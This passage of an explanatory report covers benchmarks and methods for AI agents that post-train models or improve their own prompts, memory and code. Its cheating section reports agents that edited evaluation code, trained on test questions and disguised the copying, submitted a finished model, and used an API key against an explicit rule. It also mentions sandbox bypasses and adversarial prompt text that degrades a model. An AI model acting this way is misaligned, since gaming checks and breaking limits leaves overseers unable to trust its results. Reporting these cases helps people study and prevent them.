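| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 66% |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% | 79% |

The early gains are easier than they look, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format rather than from lack of knowledge. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, random guessing would score 25%, but the base models scored only 8.5%. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models' average rose from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. Measured from 18.1%, Opus 4.6 closed 15% of the gap and Fable 5 closed 72%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and use the right format. They thought progress beyond about 30%, a score Fable 5 has well exceeded, would probably need harder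 techniques, such as reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's answers.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) shows how much the harness can contribute by comparing TrainExplorer with Claude Code, both using GLM-5.2. Claude Code scored 31.7% and TrainExplorer 39.0%. Claude Code rarely left its first strategy. It changed its data source or training objective from one run to the next only 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for TrainExplorer. TrainExplorer first chooses possible strategies from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes one component at a time to identify what caused each gain or loss. On Qwen3-1.7B, its score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the planning stage and to 34.2% without the separation of components. Pro² Agent also reads the literature first and tests one change at a time, and its team also found that this helps.

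The share of the gap closed also depends on how good the makers' version is. GPT-5.6 Sol raised Qwen3-4B from 14.3% to 41.2%, and the makers' version scores 63.8%, so Sol closed 54% of the gap. It raised SmolLM3-3B from 4.5% to 36.5%, against 44.8% for the makers' version, and closed 79%. Sol's Qwen3-4B scored higher than its SmolLM3-3B, but it closed a smaller share of the gap because the makers' version of Qwen3-4B is much stronger.

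### Why an agent can win on one skill and lose overall

GPT-5.6 Sol beats the makers at function calling but trails them by 15 points overall. Function calling means turning a request into a correctly written command for another program. The table shows its results on all seven tests, averaged over the four models.

| Skill | Test | Base models | GPT-5.6 Sol | Makers' versions | Share of the gap closed |
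|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | BFCL | 1.5% | 94.4% | 85.0% | 111% |
| Python programming | HumanEval | 12.8% | 64.0% | 71.5% | 87% |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA | 8.5% | 30.1% | 36.2% | 78% |
| School mathematics | GSM8K | 20.4% | 69.5% | 87.0% | 74% |
| Health advice | HealthBench | 9.5% | 27.4% | 43.3% | 53% |
| Creative writing | ArenaHard | 1.3% | 26.4% | 70.2% | 36% |
| Competition mathematics | AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 7.5% | 29.2% | 21% |

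PostTrainBench gives more weight to tests on which the makers' post-training gained fewer points. The weight of each test is proportional to

1 / (makers' score − base score),

so closing the whole gap on any test adds the same amount, about 6.2 points, to the overall score. On function calling the gap is 83.5 points wide, and each point counts for little. Sol's lead of 9.4 points there adds only 0.7 to its overall score. On competition mathematics the gap is 27.5 points wide, and Sol's shortfall of 21.7 points costs it 4.9. One excellent result therefore can't make up for several mediocre ones.

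The weights are a reasonable choice, but they reward progress on format as much as on knowledge. Sol closed 78% of the gap on GPQA with a score only five points above random guessing. If the gap were measured from random guessing, Sol would have closed 46% of it.

Function calling probably suits an agent with ten hours because its answers follow a strict format, which a model can learn quickly from examples. Competition mathematics, by contrast, needs long chains of correct reasoning. Creative writing has no exact answer, so a language model judges it.

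An agent that scored close to the makers would still have done a narrower job. The makers produce one model that has to handle all seven skills and many others, including safe behaviour and several languages. The agent trains a separate model for each test and can let that model's other abilities get worse. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, which was built as a general assistant. The makers also had far more resources, since official post-training can take thousands of GPU-hours. An agent that needs a model for one task may already do better to train its own, but a company that needs a general assistant can't yet hand the whole job to an agent on this evidence.

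### Cheating on PostTrainBench

In early trials, a Codex agent edited the evaluation code to raise its score, and a Claude agent downloaded a finished model instead of training the base one. Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions and had another language model inspect the code from each run. A run in which this judge finds cheating gets the base model's score. When they tested more agents, the judge still flagged 23 cases of training on test material, spread over five agents. They also describe other violations. Their examples include the following:

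- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions as training data and repeated them ten times. A comment in its code stated that the purpose was to overfit to the test.
- Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test into its training data and, in one case, renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot.
- Kimi K2.5 failed to train Qwen3-1.7B and submitted the makers' version instead. It admitted this in a note inside the script.
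- GPT-5.1 Codex Max had a key to OpenAI's models that it was allowed to use only for evaluation. After two and a half hours it noted that it must not generate training data with the key. At about the seven-hour mark, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway.

Rank and colleagues suspect that in the last case the rule was no longer in the text the model could see. Other cases are harder to classify. The public function-calling data includes a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, so an agent might use it by mistake. Opus 4.6 also studied which test questions the model it was training got wrong, and wrote training examples aimed at those weaknesses. It didn't copy the questions, but the model's final score came from the same test.

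Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues infer that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results are mixed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

The published averages already include penalties for the cheating that the judge caught, but the judge may have missed some cases and flagged some honest runs. Penalties can also make an agent look less skilled than it is. Claude Opus 5 averaged 34.1%, partly because it scored 1.5% on function calling, the same as the untrained models. Runs may have been disqualified, or the training may have failed.

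A company that wants agents to post-train models without supervision should keep the final test where the agents cannot access it. Telling these agents not to use the test data did not reliably stop them, even though they often repeated the rule in their own notes.

### Changing how a model learns

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench by finding good data, without improving the training method. AI4AI-Bench tests whether agents can improve the method itself, which could carry over to later training runs. Chi and colleagues chose ten research projects, each with a different kind of training algorithm or a related procedure, such as removing unneeded weights from a finished model. An agent has four hours on one B300 chip to improve a project's code, and can check its ideas with a quick approximate test.

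The agent then submits only the code. Chi and colleagues run it from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent could not use. They run and score the original code in the same way. This prevents the agent from submitting a model from elsewhere or choosing the version that happened to do best on the final test.

Scores run from 0 for a model that has learned nothing to 1 for a perfect result, and the original algorithm gets 0.1. For anything better than the original, the formula is

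score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance from the original result to a perfect one).

In the weight-removal task, the original code produces a model with a perplexity of 53.4. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and 1 is perfect. The best submissions reduced it to 13.0. Chi and colleagues measure progress on a logarithmic scale, so these submissions covered (ln 53.4 − ln 13.0) / ln 53.4, or 36%, of the distance to a perplexity of 1. They scored 0.42.

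The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, which means the agent's changes made the code worse than the original, though in many of these only slightly.

The scale makes the agents look weaker than they are, because perfection is often impossible. No model can predict every next word in ordinary text, so nobody could score 1 on the weight-removal task. The comparison with the original code is more informative, and it varies a great deal from task to task:

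| Task | Original code | Best of the agents' attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, tested on programming | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| Learning from another model, tested on competition mathematics | 43.6% | 44.9% |
| Training on preferences, tested on following instructions | 42.4% | 62.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on a puzzle | 17.0% | 100% |

The first two gains are small enough to be luck, since each is the best of up to 29 attempts. To get the perfect score on the puzzle, the successful agents generated many puzzles, calculated the best move at every step and trained the model to imitate those moves instead of letting it learn from rewards. This solved the task well, but it works only where a program can calculate the right answer. The best single configuration, Opus 5 at medium effort, averaged 0.288 over the ten tasks and would have averaged 0.209 without the puzzle.

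Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each submission had changed. Of 263 submissions with identifiable changes, 141 altered only how the run was carried out, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, such as the loss function, the update rule or the training data. Those 122 submissions had an average score of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger agents changed how the model learned more often, so the difference does not show that these changes caused the higher scores.

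Agents made bolder changes when they had more time to reason. At the lowest setting for reasoning effort, 8% of submissions changed how the model learned, and at the highest 64% did. The average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Agents' weakness at this work may therefore come partly from a habit of making safe changes, which developers could probably train away, as well as from a lack of ability.

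### Open research questions

Even AI4AI-Bench tells an agent which algorithm to improve and gives the result a numerical score. Researchers often have to decide for themselves what to measure and whether the evidence supports a conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could make these decisions. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome.

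Two questions are a very small sample, and authors may prefer answers like their own. But the split between engineering and judgement fits the other evidence. The agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval could also run experiments for days, but they did not match the best human method or report their findings accurately.

Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors seems to suggest the opposite, because agents did far better than two human researchers. But people had already turned an open question into something closer to a contest. Every idea received a score on the same scale, so the agents could try many and keep what worked, and Clark adds that a researcher gave them a research direction to start from. Clark also notes that the study was fairly small.

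A numerical score makes unsupervised work much more practical, because an agent can discard its bad ideas without asking anyone. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the people who knew the subject best judged the answers inadequate only after the agents had finished their work. But a score is not enough on its own, since InnovationEval had one and its agents still fell short.

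## Can a model retrain its own weights?

The agents in the previous section trained other models, and their own weights stayed the same throughout. A language model cannot edit its weights directly, because all it produces is text. But it can produce text for an ordinary training program to use. It may write training examples, choose settings such as the learning rate, or grade its own answers. The training program then updates the weights as it would with material from people:

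θ′ = U(θ, D, H)

Here θ is the current weights, D is the training data, H is the settings and U is the training program. The model supplies D, H or both, and people write U. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle write the whole update procedure as code, but that there are so many possible procedures that they are hard to build and test.

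### How SEAL works

SEAL, which stands for Self-Adapting LLMs, trains a model to write good training material for itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call this material a self-edit. In the first of their two tests, a model has to learn a short passage well enough to answer questions about it from memory:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. This list is the self-edit.
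2. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the list. To save time, it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones alone, a technique called LoRA.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing the text. Its accuracy is the self-edit's score.
4. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the program tests every self-edit three times.
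5. The program picks the best self-edit for each passage and trains the original model to write more like these 50 winners.

The updates in step 2 are temporary and are used only to score the self-edits. The lasting update, in step 5, makes the model better at writing training material.

Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They then tested the model on 974 questions about 200 new passages, updating it for one passage at a time.

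| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before SEAL | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, after SEAL | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing. SEAL's two rounds of training added 7.3 points to what the model could already do with its own statements. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is only about seven questions and could be luck. The model learned, in part, to write more detailed lists. Asking for longer lists also helped, but SEAL's training still added a similar gain on top. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

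The second test uses ARC puzzles, in which a model sees a few examples of how one grid turns into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid. For its self-edit, the model chooses from preset options whether to add altered copies of the examples, such as rotated or flipped grids, what learning rate to use, and how many passes to make through the data. The model is tuning the hyperparameters of its own training.

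A model with 1 billion parameters practised on 11 puzzles and then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the practice. The model solved none of the puzzles when its weights were left unchanged. But Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings, and a configuration designed by people scored 100%. The test shows that a small model can learn to choose reasonable settings for itself, though people chose better ones here.

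### Cost and forgetting

Every trial in SEAL requires training and testing a model. In the passage experiment, each trial took 30 to 45 seconds, and one round of practice on 50 short passages needed 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 trials, or about six hours on two H100 chips. Trials would take longer with a larger model. By contrast, when a model practises ordinary mathematics problems, a program can score each answer almost instantly by comparing it with the correct one.

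SEAL also depends on people for its evaluator, because each passage came with questions and reference answers, which most text lacks. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, but they did not test this.

Repeated updates also cause catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many different facts and skills, and training on a new passage changes them to reduce the error on that passage, without protecting what they already stored. Zweiger and colleagues measured this by updating a model on one passage after another and retesting it on all the earlier ones each time. Accuracy on the earlier passages fell gradually as the updates accumulated, but never collapsed completely.

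The researchers had not tried to prevent forgetting, but they mention possible remedies. Training could penalise self-edits that make the model worse at earlier tasks, or it could restrict updates to changes that barely affect existing knowledge. Until such methods work reliably, a developer has to retest a model's other abilities after each update. An agent that writes what it learns into a file avoids the problem because its weights don't change. For a single passage, putting the text in the prompt is simpler still, and Qwen2.5-7B could already understand it there. Retraining makes more sense when there is too much material to fit in the prompt.

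### Self-play with code as the judge

A model that sets its own problems needs far less material from people. The best-known precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determined who had won, so no person had to score the games. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses the programming language Python to check the model's answers.

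Each of their problems has three parts: a program p, an input i, and the output o = p(i). Suppose that the program returns the second-smallest number in a list. With the input [7, 3, 9], the output is 7. The system can hide any one of the parts:

- If it hides the output, the model has to work out what the program will return.
- If it hides the input, the model has to find one that produces 7. [7, 1] is as good an answer as the original list, and Python can confirm this by running the program.
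- If it hides the program, the model has to write one that fits the examples.

One model both proposes the problems and solves them. Python runs each proposed program first, rejects those that fail and supplies the correct answer for the rest. The model then attempts the problem several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing the problem is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

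The model earns a reward of 0.75 for proposing a problem that it solves in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one that it solves in six. It earns nothing for a problem that it solves every time or never. As the model gets better at solving problems, it has to propose harder ones to earn the same reward.

Although this training used only code, it raised the scores of two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters by 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics tests. Among the versions specialised for programming, larger models gained more overall: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues report that their best system scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier systems trained on problems from people.

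Zhao and colleagues describe the method as using zero data, but this applies only to the self-play stage. The Qwen models had already learned from a huge amount of human text, and people designed the three kinds of problem and the reward. Self-play can also change a model in ways its developers did not want. A version based on Llama 3.1 occasionally wrote reasoning that the researchers found concerning, and they call for future work on safer training.

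### When the model grades itself

In many subjects no program can check the answer, so some researchers let the model grade itself. *Dr. Zero* (2026) summarises an influential approach from 2024, self-rewarding language models, in which the model judges its own outputs and its preferences become the training data for the next round. *J-Zero* (2026) combines a judge with self-play, so that one system sets problems, solves them and assesses the results.

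Self-grading can work because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. But Zweiger and colleagues argue that the model's current ability to judge answers limits all such methods. If a model grades a faulty proof as correct, training on that grade makes the fault more likely to recur.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replace the verdict with a vote. They start with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round works as follows:

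1. The Challenger practises writing questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that match the most common one. If five of the ten match, the reward is 1. If nine match, it is 0.2. Questions that are too similar to others lose some of this reward.
2. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions. The Solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, the answer that the system treats as correct.
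3. The system discards questions on which fewer than three or more than seven answers match the label. The first group is often badly worded, and the second is too easy.
4. The Solver trains on the remaining questions and earns a reward whenever it gives the answer on the label.

A vote among a model's answers can be right more often than the model itself, because right answers match and wrong ones tend to differ. If four of ten answers are 12 and the other six are all different, the label is 12, even though the model would usually give another answer. On the first round's questions, the untrained model was right 48% of the time and the labels were right 79% of the time, so training moved the model towards better answers than it normally gave. The vote fails when a question tends to produce one particular mistake, because the wrong answers then match and training makes the mistake more common.

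Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to between 49% and 50% (the paper's tables give different figures). Training the same model on human-labelled problems gave an average only 0.6 points above the higher R-Zero figure. Other models gained 2 to 5 points in mathematics.

Label quality fell as the questions became harder. With GPT-4o's answers as the standard, labels were 79% accurate in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The accuracy gap between the labels and the Solver about to train on them shrank from 31 points to 18, so the Solver had less to learn from each vote. Both measures treat GPT-4o's answers as always correct. When Huang and colleagues used Gemini as the judge instead, accuracy was lower throughout. The table gives these results and those for a version in which a single model played both roles.

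| Round | Labels right, two models | Mathematics score, two models | Labels right, one model | Mathematics score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 33.8% | 43.9% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the score dropped in the fourth. Wrong labels only partly explain the drop. A smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model still improved slightly in a round when fewer than half of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and exaggerates its existing biases.

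The version with one model did worse in every round. Huang and colleagues think a model becomes overconfident when it answers questions it wrote. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its answers come from Python, so the model's confidence cannot make a wrong answer count as right.

Later work suggests that the decline after three rounds is not inevitable. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to models that work with images, and average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reintroduces a small amount of human data. The Challenger receives a few human examples before it writes new questions, and the Solver trains on a mixture of human and generated ones.

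Mathematics and code came first because their answers are easy to check without a person. Running a program shows whether it returns the right value, and correct solutions to an equation usually end in the same number, so the most common answer can be rewarded. Two good essays on the same subject may not share a single sentence, so there is no most common answer to reward. Huang and colleagues say that creative writing and dialogue remain difficult for this reason. According to *LongZero* (2026), researchers have since extended self-play to games and agents, where an environment can provide feedback. *Dr. Zero* reports that earlier methods needed a lot of computing for agents that search in several steps, and often did poorly on open-domain questions. Its agents write questions that they can verify with a search engine.

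### Teaching a model to train models

Self-play improves a model's answers but does not teach it to run a training project. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, try to train that skill into a model's weights. RSI-Dojo is a collection of 281 practice tasks. In each one, an agent has to train a model to do better on a particular dataset.

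An automatic process created the tasks. It found 547 candidates by searching an existing evaluation platform and three years of papers from leading conferences. Agents located the data and rebuilt the tests, 315 of which ran successfully. The process then removed tests that gave unstable results and those on which a stronger model did not clearly beat a weaker one.

Frontier models attempted the tasks, with up to five hours for each attempt. Gao and colleagues removed recorded sessions that contained cheating or common errors, such as leaving the trained model unable to end its answers, and sessions that had not improved the target model. They then trained two smaller Qwen models to imitate the remaining 324. On a shorter version of PostTrainBench, the larger Qwen model scored 53.3 when they filtered the sessions by both behaviour and outcome, compared with 30.7 for behaviour alone and 26.1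 for outcome alone.

On the full PostTrainBench, the test of post-training from the previous section, the results were as follows:

| Agent | Before RSI-Dojo | After RSI-Dojo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.1% | 30.0% |

The untrained target models score 7.5%, so the smaller agent had achieved almost nothing before this training. The larger agent closed 13% of the gap to the makers' versions before training and 51% after. It roughly matched GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 in the same setup, though DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4%. It remained weak at competition mathematics, partly because few of the recorded attempts at hard mathematical tasks had succeeded, so it had little to imitate.

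This is strong evidence that a fairly small model can learn post-training from examples. However, the examples came from other models, and the agents used the skill only on targets with at most 4 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues say they have not yet used their models to train improved successors, but plan to. That would be a harder test, because a 35-billion-parameter model takes more computing to train and already does well on many of the basic skills that the small targets lack.

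### Models in public use

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, says that its M2.7 model took part in its own development. That could mean, for example, that the model debugged training code or prepared data while people decided which training runs to start and which version to release.

No developer has publicly reported a deployed frontier model that updates its own weights without a human decision to release the result. Companies may have gone further in private. In the published experiments described here, the largest retrained model had 35 billion parameters, and researchers ran every experiment outside public use.

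Because retraining can make a model forget what it learned earlier, companies have a practical reason to keep people in charge of releasing updates. An update that improves a model's mathematics may damage its programming or its safe behaviour, and a mathematics test would not detect this. A model could still write its own problems, check the answers with code and retrain a copy of itself without anyone approving each step, as long as people test the copy before it replaces the version in use.

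## Can an agent rewrite its own prompts, memory and tools?

The harness is the easiest part for an agent to change, because it consists of text and code. An edit takes effect the next time the agent runs, and restoring the old file undoes it. The model's weights don't change, so an edit can't cause the forgetting that retraining can. The harness is also the only part that many users can change, because they rent a model from another company and have no access to its weights.

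The smallest change an agent can make to itself is to reword a prompt. A larger one is to add to a memory that it carries from task to task, and the largest is to rewrite the program that runs it.

### How GEPA improves a prompt

Reinforcement learning reduces each attempt at a task to a number. If a program fails to compile, the model earns a zero, and it may take thousands of attempts before training has worked out what to change. But the compiler also printed an error message, which a language model can read. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built a prompt optimiser around this observation. It works as follows:

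1. People supply a simple prompt, an evaluator and some practice tasks, which the system divides into a feedback set and a selection set.
2. The system picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few tasks from the feedback set.
3. It collects the traces, which include the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the score and any comments from the evaluator.
4. A language model reads the traces, works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
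5. The system runs the new version on the same few tasks. If the score rises, the new prompt joins the pool, and the system tests it on the whole selection set.
6. When the budget runs out, the system returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

If the agent uses several prompts, GEPA edits them in turn.

Step 2 does not simply take the best prompt so far. GEPA keeps every prompt that achieves the highest score on at least one task in the selection set, and picks among them at random, favouring those that win on more tasks. Suppose that three prompts have these scores (invented numbers):

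| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.63 |

Prompt C has a better average than B, but GEPA drops it because A beats it on every task. GEPA keeps B because it must contain something useful for task 3 that A lacks. The next edit has a 75% chance of starting from A and a 25% chance of starting from B. On four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the system always edited the best prompt.

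GEPA's prompts are much more detailed than the ones it starts with. One experiment used questions that require two searches, the second building on the first. The original prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version explains that the first search usually covers only one part of the question, and tells the model to look for what is missing. For example, if the question asks about the population of a whole region and the first search found only that of a small parish, the model should search for the region.

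Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against the average of its group. They applied both to the same system, based on the open model Qwen3-8B. GRPO changed the model's weights and used 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts at a task) for each benchmark, while GEPA changed only the prompts and used 3,936 on average.

| Benchmark | Skill | Original | GRPO | GEPA |
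|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several searches | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | Checking claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | Delegating work without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

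GEPA's average lead is about 6 points, and more than 90% of it comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. Both require the model to search in several steps, and a short prompt leaves out a lot that the model could use. Changing the weights worked better on competition mathematics, where the reasoning itself is difficult. The results suggest that a better prompt mainly helps a model apply abilities it already has.

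A new prompt can also do harm. GEPA has an optional step that combines prompts from different branches of the search. With Qwen3-8B, this step lowered the IFBench score to 28.2, compared with 36.9 for the original prompt, even though the combined system had looked best on the selection set. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to find extra text that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. It added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The model had started copying the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of answering. Few people would guess from reading this prompt that it would do so much damage, so even a change of wording needs to be tested.

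### A memory that keeps its details

GEPA normally optimises a prompt before anyone uses it. An agent with a memory can keep learning from each task it attempts, often by having the model rewrite its notes after every task. These rewrites can lower accuracy. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that kept such notes while working on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated applications such as email. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without notes.

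Language models tend to summarise when they rewrite a long text, and a single bad summary can erase everything the agent has collected. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. To prevent it, their system, ACE, keeps a playbook of separate items, each containing one strategy, fact or common mistake, and never rewrites the whole playbook. Each item has an identification number and two counters for how often it has helped and how often it has misled the agent.

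The same language model plays three roles. As the Generator, it attempts a task and marks which playbook items were useful. As the Reflector, it studies the attempt and draws lessons from it. As the Curator, it turns these lessons into a few new or corrected items. An ordinary program then merges these items into the playbook, so the model cannot shorten the rest. The program also removes near-duplicates.

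Zhang and colleagues report that ACE beat other methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial analysis. On AppWorld, it did not need to be given correct answers, because the agent could learn from whether its code ran and what the applications returned. With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, it matched the average score of the public leaderboard's top system, which used GPT-4.1.

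The two teams disagree about how long prompts should be. Agrawal and colleagues see short prompts as an advantage because users pay for every token the model reads, and GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than those of an earlier optimiser. Zhang and colleagues see a bias towards brevity that removes details specialised work depends on. Both could be right about different tasks, since one general rule about searching may cover thousands of questions, while an agent that operates many applications needs to remember the quirks of each. ACE also relies on the model to ignore playbook items that do not apply, which becomes a less safe assumption as the playbook grows.

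### From STOP to agents that edit their own code

An agent can use its memory to work around a poor tool, but it has to edit the tool's code to improve it. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a measure of success, uses GPT-4 to write several improved versions, and returns the best. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new version by how well it improved other programs.

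GPT-4 proposed several known search methods, such as genetic algorithms, and the resulting improver did significantly better than the original improver on a small set of tasks. Zelikman and colleagues point out that this is not full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changed. They also measured how often the generated code bypassed a sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

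STOP edited a program for improving programs. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (Robeyns et al., 2025), applied the idea to a complete coding agent, which solves programming tasks and also edits its own code. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem by changing the project's code so that it passes hidden tests.

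SICA built each new version on the best one so far. This can lead to a dead end, which the Darwin Gödel Machine was designed to avoid.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a different team from the one behind ACE, began with a deliberately simple coding agent. It had a command line and an editing tool that could only show or overwrite whole files. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. The system then produced 80 new agents, one at a time or a few in parallel:

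1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads records of the parent's failures and describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the most promising agents then face another 140.
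5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of working children it already has. It is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is its number of working children. An agent that solved 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solved 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick it. No agent's chance falls to zero unless it has a perfect score.

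Weak agents can have strong descendants. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench did worse than their own parents. How an agent implements an idea also matters. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) mentions two agents that both set out to make the editing tool more precise; one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%. A system that dropped the idea after the first attempt would have missed one of its most useful changes.

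The best agent could view selected lines of a file and replace an exact piece of text without rewriting the rest. It also made several attempts at a problem, took earlier attempts into account, and had a model choose the best result.

People had still designed the process around the agents. The human contributions that Li and colleagues list include the starting agent, the benchmarks, the sandbox, and the rules for the archive and for choosing parents. The agents could not change any of these. A later system, Hyperagents, also lets agents edit the improvement procedure.

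### What the self-editing achieved

On SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search. Zhang and colleagues then tested the first agent and the best agent on all of Polyglot. The first solved 14.2% of the tasks and the best solved 30.7%. This smaller gain is the better estimate, because the search tends to select agents that happen to do well on the tasks it uses.

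They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made a larger difference than self-editing. Without the archive, the system gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. With the archive but without self-editing, the original agent wrote all the changes, and the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Most of the improvement did not depend on the editor improving. The rest might have, although the comparison is not quite fair because the complete run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while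 each run without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000. On Polyglot, three runs of the complete system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there was not due to chance.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and much of the money went on testing. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. Roughly half of the 80 new agents could still edit code and so went on to the 60-task stage, and testing them all would cost about $14,000. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost only $5 with o3-mini, the cheaper model used there.

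Zhang and colleagues evolved one agent on SWE-bench and another on Polyglot, then put other models into the finished harnesses to check whether the gains would carry over.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
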